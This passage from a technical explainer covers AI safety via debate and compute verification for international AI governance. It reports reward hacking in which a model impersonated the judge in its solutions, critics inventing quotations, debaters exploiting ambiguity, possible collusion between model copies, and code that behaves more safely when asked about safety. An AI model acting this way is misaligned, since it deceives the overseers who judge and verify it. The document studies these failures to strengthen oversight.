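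Challengers also have to see the numbers that enter and leave the private component. If it is a single matrix with 4,096 columns, 4,096 independent inputs and their outputs are enough to calculate every weight, apart from rounding. Each token supplies one pair, so a few long prompts could reveal the whole matrix. A zero-knowledge proof cannot prevent this, because the leak comes from the inputs and outputs, not the proof. The company would need a private component that is hard to reconstruct from its behaviour, or would have to extend the proof to more of the model, which would take more computation.

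## From refereed computation to AI safety via debate

Dispute games and cryptographic proofs both require a program that specifies what the provider should have computed. Many tasks people give AI systems have no such program. For example, nobody can write code that decides whether a long contract protects a client, and an expert may need days to read every clause. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems for such tasks by having two of them argue in front of a human judge, who rules on the one narrow point where the argument ends.

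### The rules of debate

Both debaters answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements up to a set limit, and the judge picks a winner. Training rewards a debater for winning and penalises it for losing. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge can check this last statement without fully comparing the two places.

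The parts correspond roughly to those of a dispute game:

| Dispute game | Debate |
|---|---|
| provider that claims a result | debater that gives an answer |
| challenger | opposing debater |
| referee who can carry out one step | judge who can assess one narrow claim |
| agreed program and input | question in ordinary language |
| disputed step | leaf claim, where the argument stops branching |
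| bond | reward during training |

Refereed delegation and debate differ most in their assumptions about honesty. Refereed delegation assumes that one provider is honest. In debate, developers do not know whether either system is honest and rely on training to make the systems honest, which works only if honest arguments win. Irving and colleagues' central claim is therefore that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as a question for experiments.

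### What a weak judge can decide

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are up to 100. The answer is 25, but Alice counts 91 as a prime and claims 26. She has to split her total, and claims 15 primes up to 50 and 11 above. Bob points to the upper half, which has only 10. Alice splits that range in turn, and they continue until only 91 is left. The judge checks some additions and tests one number, which fails because 91 is 7 × 13. A debate over numbers of up to *n* binary digits takes only about *n* rounds, even though there are 2ⁿ candidates.

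Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The proof writes a debate as a formula. Let *H* be the judge's decision, *q* the question and *x*₀, *x*₁, … the debaters' statements. Alice wins if she has an opening statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on, that makes the judge accept:

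∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …)

By a standard theorem, one can write every PSPACE problem in this form, because Alice and Bob can bisect the computation. A machine with *S* bits of memory has at most 2^*S* different states, so it either stops within that many steps or loops forever. Bisecting its run therefore takes about *S* rounds and leaves the judge a single step to check.

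The judge needs to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a circuit of *s* logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, the gate's value and its two inputs, a total of log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a billion gates.

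Debating honestly can require an infeasible amount of computation. A machine with only 100 bits of memory can run for about 10³⁰ steps, and Alice, the honest debater, would have to know its state halfway through. In refereed delegation, the honest party can answer every question because it has run the program itself. The PSPACE theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not show that a real AI system could win by being honest.

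### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption for computations of manageable length. The paper models a task as a set of instructions that can consult an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. The oracle stands for human judgment, so one instruction might be to ask a person whether a clause is clear. The debaters predict the answers from their training, while the judge has to ask real people.

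If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the protocol would be simple. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a computation of *T* steps with oracle questions of length *l*, the theorem gives these limits:

- The honest debater's work is proportional to *T* log *T*, little more than the computation itself.
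- The judge's work is proportional to *l* log *T*.
- The number of human judgments is a constant that does not depend on *T*.

The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol uses cross-examination, in which the judge and debaters can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other.

Real people disagree, so another protocol uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would say the study has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, the judge asks several people and compares their answers with Alice's prediction.

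Small errors in such predictions can add up over many steps, as rounding differences can in TAO. The theorem therefore assumes that the instructions are *K*-Lipschitz, which means that if no answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by at most *K*δ. The number of human judgments is then proportional to *K*². The theorem guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, so the judge has to repeat the debate to be more certain.

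A constant number of human judgments can still be large. With *K* = 1, the published formula gives about 20 million judgments for one disputed step. A proof of this kind does not need to keep the constant small, and a practical version might need far fewer judgments, but the theorem does not establish that.

Debate uses a second debater because the main theorems about proofs from a single prover fail when a computation can consult a black-box oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that one prover is enough if the task is robust, meaning that the result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. One of their protocols then needs a number of human judgments proportional to 1/ε. They consider it unrealistic to require two equally able AI systems, at least one of them truthful, as debate does.

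### When neither side can find the flaw

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out every step in a form that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the resulting writing can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system reached its answer quickly. Recursive debate avoids this by having Alice split a claim into a few subclaims and Bob pick one for her to split further. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges and found a serious weakness, which they call the obfuscated argument problem.

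They illustrate it with a huge number that is the product of two unknown primes. Bob knows from a fast test that the number is not prime. Alice claims that it is, and splits her claim in two: the number has no prime factor below some value *X*, and none above. Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but if he could always tell which, he could factor the number, which is thought to be infeasible. If he guesses, the chance that a given factor is still in the range he is checking after 20 splits is only about one in a million.

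Bob knows the right answer without having followed the steps in Alice's argument, so unlike the honest party in a dispute game, he has no record of his own to compare with hers.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that the prime example would fool a judge in practice, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. Their physics debates were more worrying, because honest arguments also ran to dozens of steps and an error in any step could ruin the conclusion. In both cases, the judge saw a long argument that one side called sound and the other said probably had an error somewhere. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it takes many flaws to make it fail.

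### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a person can judge it.

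Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she gets the direction right, and loses if she gets it wrong. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, so Bob gives each a probability of 90%. If Alice picks one at random and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so her average gain is zero.

However, Bob could also give a probability of 90% to each of ten true subclaims, which would cast doubt on a correct argument that needs all ten. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose a conclusion depends on what most studies find, and two thirds of them support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten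 subclaims, ρ is 10.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if she has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol rejects a true claim that has only unstable arguments, which they regard as erring on the side of safety. Bob's computation includes a factor of *q* × 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, or about 10 billion when *q* is 10, so Alice can use only a few subclaims at a time. The first preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and corrected the error.

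*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with a simpler rule. Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random for further debate. If Alice says that two thirds of 99 papers support a false claim, Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking a paper she has misrepresented. If she relies on only 50 of the 99, a single error would overturn the majority, so Bob can object.

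Over *d* levels of splitting, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. Three levels of 99 subclaims produce 970,299 leaf claims, but if ρ is 4, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate. Over about 300 debates, he would catch it with 99% probability. Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one makes honesty the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

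Stability does not reduce the number of debates needed for the exact computations in earlier sections. A run of *T* steps splits into two halves that must both be correct, so ρ is 2, and reaching a single step takes log₂ *T* levels. The number of debates needed is therefore proportional to 2^(log₂ *T*) = *T*. Bisection handles these computations easily only because the honest party has its own record of the run.

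### Using two provers to compare two models

Some questions have no agreed procedure, but an experiment can settle them. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti and colleagues consider a researcher who must choose between two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction requires an expensive laboratory experiment. The researcher can consult two powerful provers but doesn't know which one is honest.

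Only the inputs on which the models disagree can show which is better. If they disagree on one protein in a million, ordinary sampling would rarely find such a case. The provers therefore supply a sample of disagreements and report the correct answers. The protocol guarantees that the sample is properly random. If the provers' reports differ, the researcher runs one of the disputed experiments and accepts the answers of the prover that was right.

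With high probability, the chosen model's error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. If ε is 0.1 and the better model is wrong 1% of the time, the chosen one is wrong at most 1.1% of the time. The researcher needs only one experiment, and the communication grows with 1/ε². This guarantee holds when all inputs are equally likely and each answer is either right or wrong. For more general measures of error, the factor is 3 + ε.

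Without prior knowledge of the models, the work the provers must do to achieve this precision can grow exponentially with the length of the input, and Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol can avoid this. A looser guarantee that also allows a small absolute error needs far fewer queries from the provers.

### Where the comparison fails

A hash prevents a provider from changing its claim later, but a dishonest debater using ordinary language can reinterpret what it said. In Barnes and Christiano's trials, debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The proposed remedy is to save a copy of the AI system when it makes a statement, which serves much the same purpose as a commitment, and to question that copy later without telling it how the debate continued.

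A referee who repeats an addition gets the same result however the parties present their case, but a human judge's decision may depend on the presentation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can prove a true claim and still mislead the judge by choosing how to frame the evidence, so guaranteeing honesty about the claim does not make the whole interaction safe.

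The debaters are also often copies of one model. If training has left both unable to detect an error, neither will point it out, just as two providers with the same faulty software will report matching results. Copies might also learn to cooperate, which poses the same danger as collusion between providers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should study what models can learn through debate, not only which problems a judge can verify.

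### Experiments with human judges

According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debate improved judges' accuracy on questions about short stories in a 2023 study, but an earlier study with shorter debates had found no benefit. The 2023 judges could not read the story, so the debaters were their only source of quotations.

Two recent studies recorded people's answers before and after a debate between AI systems. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease in 448 debates between two copies of GPT-4o. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to debate little-known scientific and technical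 developments and collected 507 human judgments over five experiments. Both studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

| | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

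Debate helped in both experiments, but 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing between two answers, given about 100 judgments per experiment. The comparison also favours debate, because its judges always hear a case for the right answer, while half the judges in a consultancy hear only a case for the wrong one. In Rahman and colleagues' study, about half the judges who started with the correct answer gave it up when a consultant argued against it.

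### Experiments with AI judges

Carro and colleagues found mixed results when weaker AI models judged the same debates. In one setting, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 79.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, although chance could explain the fall.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. A model answered 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answers, and a weaker model judged them. Here the single adviser used for comparison could argue for its own answer, which makes the test fairer. Debate improved judging for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

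In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Further rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one good critique gave most of the benefit.

All these experiments used models without further training, but debate is meant as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. In ordinary training against this judge, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic.

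Adding a critic largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. It then stayed near that peak, whereas accuracy without a critic declined. A developer who lacks the true answers cannot tell when to stop training, so this stability may matter more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the first debater reply restored most of the lost accuracy, although a reply had made no difference with the normal judge. Both debaters used the same weights, and a computer could check the answers to the problems. None of these experiments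 reduced an argument to a single leaf claim, so they did not test the protocols with proven guarantees.

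## Possible use in AI governance and compute accounting

Rules on AI development raise some questions that a program can settle, such as how much computation a company used to train a model. Dispute games may suit these questions better than debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed for questions that no program can settle. Interest in such rules grew in 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Two months later, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly.

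A company or country that slows down alone risks falling behind, so each would want evidence that the others were slowing down too. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can get such evidence. At a summit in May 2026, the US and China agreed to hold talks on AI safety, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists verification among the concerns that could disrupt the talks.

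### What an inspector would want to confirm

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, divide the problem into four questions:

- Did the declared models and outputs really come from the stated code, data and computation?
- Do they follow the rules, for example by passing a required safety test?
- Did the known data centres do any other large-scale AI work?
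- Are there hidden data centres?

A dispute game addresses the first question. It can also help with the second if the test is a fixed program, because running a model on agreed test questions and scoring the answers is a computation that someone else can repeat. It can't address the last two, which concern work that nobody has declared.

In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification tools, gives examples of claims that states might want to check. A developer might have to show that it is training with agreed code and data, or that a service runs a specific model that has passed certain tests. Another possible claim is that a group of machines is only running models, not training them. A dispute game could help with the first two claims, but the third requires evidence about everything the machines did.

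### A dispute between a developer and a rival's inspectors

The procedure below is for inspectors checking a training run by a developer in a rival country. It combines Verde's search with a trusted cluster, an idea from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). A trusted cluster is a small group of machines, cut off from outside networks, that both sides have reason to trust. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspectors supply and operate the machines, and the developer controls what information leaves the building.

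1. Before training, the developer commits to the code, the operator graph, the random seed and the order of the data.
2. During training, it commits to a hash of the state after every step and saves checkpoints, as in Verde.
3. Afterwards, the inspectors choose parts of the run at random. The developer brings the necessary checkpoints and data into the trusted cluster.
4. The inspectors repeat those parts and compare their hashes with the committed ones. If the hashes match, they report a pass and nothing else leaves the cluster.
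5. If the hashes differ, Verde's second phase narrows the dispute to one operator, which a neutral referee repeats.

Without a referee, a reported mismatch would be one government's claim against another's. The inspectors might have made a mistake, or invented the mismatch to get a rival's data centre closed. The referee exposes a dishonest developer and also protects an honest one from a false accusation.

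Both governments have to trust the referee's machine, which rules out most AI chips. An ordinary processor running an emulator may be enough. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a program that exactly imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs without using a GPU. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating an AI chip takes around 10,000 times as much computation as the original work, which is far too much for a training run. But if a training step has 5,000 operators of equal size, emulating one of them takes only about as much computation as two ordinary steps. Cankaya's emulator covers the forward pass of a language model, so someone would have to extend it to the backward pass and the optimizer.

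### Counting the operations in a training run

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the US and China, that would restrict the scale of AI training. To enforce such a limit, inspectors have to measure how much computation a training run used.

Inspectors can count the operations in a training run without the weights or the data if the committed graph records the size of every tensor. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes about 2*mkn* operations, half of them multiplications and half additions. The inspectors add up the operations in one training step and multiply by the number of steps.

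There is also a shortcut. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes twice as much work, because it calculates one gradient to send to the previous layer and another for the weight itself. This makes six operations per parameter per token:

total operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The results are close to the totals that Shavit lists for two well-known language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla.

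| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimate | Shavit's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B | 1.6 billion | 400 billion | 3.8 × 10²¹ | not listed |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.88 × 10²³ | 5.76 × 10²³ |

The shortcut leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with each other in the attention layers, which grows with the length of the text. It also needs adjusting for models such as Llama 4 Maverick, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Counting all of Maverick's parameters would give a total more than 20 times too high. Counting operations from the graph avoids both problems.

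A developer could try to get around a limit by splitting one long training run into several short ones. If the limit were 10²³ operations, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would fall just below it, at 9.6 × 10²². The developer could then start a second run from the finished weights of the first and declare them to be random starting weights. Shavit proposes requiring developers to generate their starting weights from a short seed with a known program, so that inspectors can check them. A run that openly starts from an existing model would have to include that model's operations in its total.

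### Comparing the count with the machines' time

Inspectors can also use the count to look for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In one version, the inspectors calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken and compare the result with the hours for which the chips were active:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

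Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. Baker and colleagues say about 50% is already common in training. Inspectors should assume the program is efficient, because underestimating utilization could let undeclared work go undetected.

Reproducible software makes this comparison difficult. Open-1B's 48 GPUs ran for 27.8 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. If they were all H100s, the declared training should have taken only about 2,100 GPU-hours at 50% utilization, using Shavit's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100. The other 93% of the time would be enough for 14 more runs of the same size. The gap has an innocent explanation, which is that the reproducible operators and the hashing slowed training considerably. Inspectors could time the same software on their trusted cluster and use the measured speed in the comparison. But a developer who secretly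 found a faster way to produce the same bits could use the time saved for undeclared work.

A developer could also declare operations it never carried out, to explain time spent on something else. Verde's hashes only partly prevent this. The developer must know the output of every operator in the graph, but when an operator repeats an earlier calculation, the developer can copy the earlier output. The inspectors therefore have to search the graph for duplicated or unnecessary work.

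### How many parts to repeat

The inspectors' chance of finding a false part of the run depends on sampling. The dispute game begins only if their result conflicts with the developer's.

Suppose a share *f* of the segments is false, meaning that the committed starting state does not lead to the committed final state. If the run has many segments, the formula for randomly sampled proofs also gives the number of picks, *s*, that inspectors need to find at least one false segment with probability *p*:

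*s* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*)

| Share of segments that are false | Picks for a 90% chance | Picks for a 95% chance | Picks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

These numbers hardly change with the length of the run, so shorter segments reduce the computation needed for the check. Open-1B's published checkpoints divide its training into 810 segments of about 100 steps. If eight segments (about 1%) are false, the inspectors have to repeat 252 segments, or 31% of the training, for a 95% chance of finding a false one. If they check single steps instead, and 1% of the steps are false, they have to repeat only about 300 steps, or 0.4% of the training.

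The developer has more work, because it must restore the state before each chosen step. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, it re-runs about 50 steps for each chosen step, or up to 18% of the training in total. It can do this on its own machines, because the inspectors can check each restored state against the committed hash.

Sampling is poor at finding rare tampering. If only eight isolated steps are false, inspectors have to repeat about 31% of the run, even when they check single steps. If only one is false, they have a 0.4% chance of finding it with 300 samples. Baker and colleagues warn of "glue-ing" attacks, in which a developer presents pieces of different training runs as one continuous run, so that every step is genuine except at the joins. They recommend tests that cover the whole run with little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

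A rival could avoid these gaps by repeating the entire run, which might be worthwhile for a small but worrying model. For the largest models, the rival would need as much hardware as the developer and would have to do the forbidden or restricted training itself, inside the trusted cluster.

### Checking a deployed model

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes it as technically tractable and commercially useful to prove which version of a model is running. A user or regulator could use such a proof to check whether the model in service is the one that outside testers examined.

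Inspectors can rerun random requests from the service's logs. Cankaya tested the widely used serving programs vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers without special settings for repeatability. Repeated runs gave identical bits if the type of GPU, the software, the number format, the division of work among GPUs and the batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were some integer-compressed models whose kernels added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

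Most of these conditions stay fixed while a service runs, so the company only has to log one extra number per forward pass, the batch size. The content of other users' requests made no difference, so inspectors could fill the rest of the batch with arbitrary text instead of asking for private conversations.

If inspectors accept small differences as rounding error, a dishonest operator can hide messages in them or alter the serving software to make room for secret work. Exact comparison makes any difference a reason to investigate, and a dispute about it could go to the referee.

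### Where rivals help, and where the game falls short

Rival states have a good reason to check each other, because an undetected violation by one could leave the other behind in a technology it considers vital. They don't need to trust each other, or to trust an international agency that has its own large computing centre. Mutual checking could still fail if both governments preferred to overlook each other's violations.

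Undeclared computation is a bigger problem. A developer could answer every question about its declared run correctly while training a forbidden model in another building. The dispute game would never begin for that hidden run, because there would be no commitment for anyone to challenge.

The inspectors also need the weights, the data and suitable hardware. The trusted cluster therefore has to hold some of a company's most valuable secrets, since a zero-knowledge proof would hide the weights and data only from the referee. If the inspectors use the same type of chip as the developer, that chip may contain a backdoor, especially if it was made in the developer's country. If they use another type, the developer has to convert its code, and rounding may differ.

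A developer cannot commit to the training data in advance when the model generates its own examples, as in much reinforcement learning. The developer could commit to each batch as the model produces it, but the inspectors would then have to check the data generation as well as the training.

Scale is another obstacle. Baker and colleagues focus on runs that use thousands of chips for several months. The exact replay of Open-1B covered 48 GPUs, and no one has published an equivalent for a training run spread across several clusters. Without exact replay, inspectors would have to accept results within a tolerance.

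Even an exact match shows only that the developer followed its declared code. Baker and colleagues describe training code that copies finished weights out of the "data" instead of learning them, and code that switches to a safer model when it receives a question about safety. A referee would confirm that each operator in such a program ran correctly. Inspectors would have to look for the trick themselves, though the operator graph would help, since real training code has a forward pass, a backward pass and an update.

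Finally, a state may ignore the verdict. A blockchain contract can take a losing party's bond automatically, but no referee can do this to a government. Baker and colleagues say the other side could respond with sanctions, export controls, an end to its own compliance or, at the extreme, cyber or military attacks. When the evidence is ambiguous, they suggest milder steps, such as further questions, a focused investigation or a temporary pause at a data centre. A clear ruling on one operator could make it harder to dismiss a violation as a technical fault, but it would not make the other side act on it.

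### What governance researchers have proposed

Shavit's 2023 plan is meant to cover both declared and undeclared training runs. Each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, at random times, and store a hash of it. The developer would have to produce a record of the training that led to each snapshot. Inspectors would rerun random segments of that training on a trusted cluster. They would also inspect a random sample of chips in person, using an international register of chip owners.

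Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine if a developer with 100,000 H100s carried out an illegal run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which takes 115,000 chip-days. To finish in 30 days, the developer needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of its stock. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips would save at least one during the month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and inspecting about 63 chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding some. The 90% figure applies only to runs that reach at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot saved before a run passes the limit isn't evidence of a violation.

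Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could inspect ten million chips around the world, each three times as fast as an H100. That is slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. A weakness of the plan is that no known method proves that a training record is genuine. Shavit also suggests that inspectors could ask the developer to recompute extra checkpoints between two saved ones on its own machines. Bisection also involves such requests, but Shavit does not add a second party to answer them or a referee to check the last step.

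Later proposals combine several kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six layers: secure chips, taps on the network between chips, power sensors combined with repeated samples of the work, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence services. Each layer is meant to provide evidence even if another fails. They consider the layers that depend on people closest to ready, and say someone could probably get around the technical ones until research progresses.

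*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) relies on secure hardware that records what the chips do. A data centre that accounted for nearly all its significant work in this way could support a limited claim that no large forbidden run had taken place there. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of secure hardware with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model, in which the protection added less than 5% to the computation. However, a rival state would be unlikely to accept this arrangement, because outsiders could not inspect all the code and Google's own services signed and checked the report of what the machine had run.

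Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes the design closest to a dispute game. Network taps record what enters and leaves a data centre, and each side repeats samples of the work on computers it trusts. If their results differ, somebody has to decide which computer is wrong, and bisection could narrow the disagreement to one operator in the computation. Amodo is building a pilot with network taps and a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs, but it uses DiFR, which compares outputs within a tolerance.

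None of these governance proposals uses a dispute game as a main method. Refereed protocols appear instead in technical work such as Verde and Anchuri and colleagues' paper on inference. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) group the options into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that they vary in maturity. The AViD workshop's report lists evidence about how much computation training used as a direction for future research.
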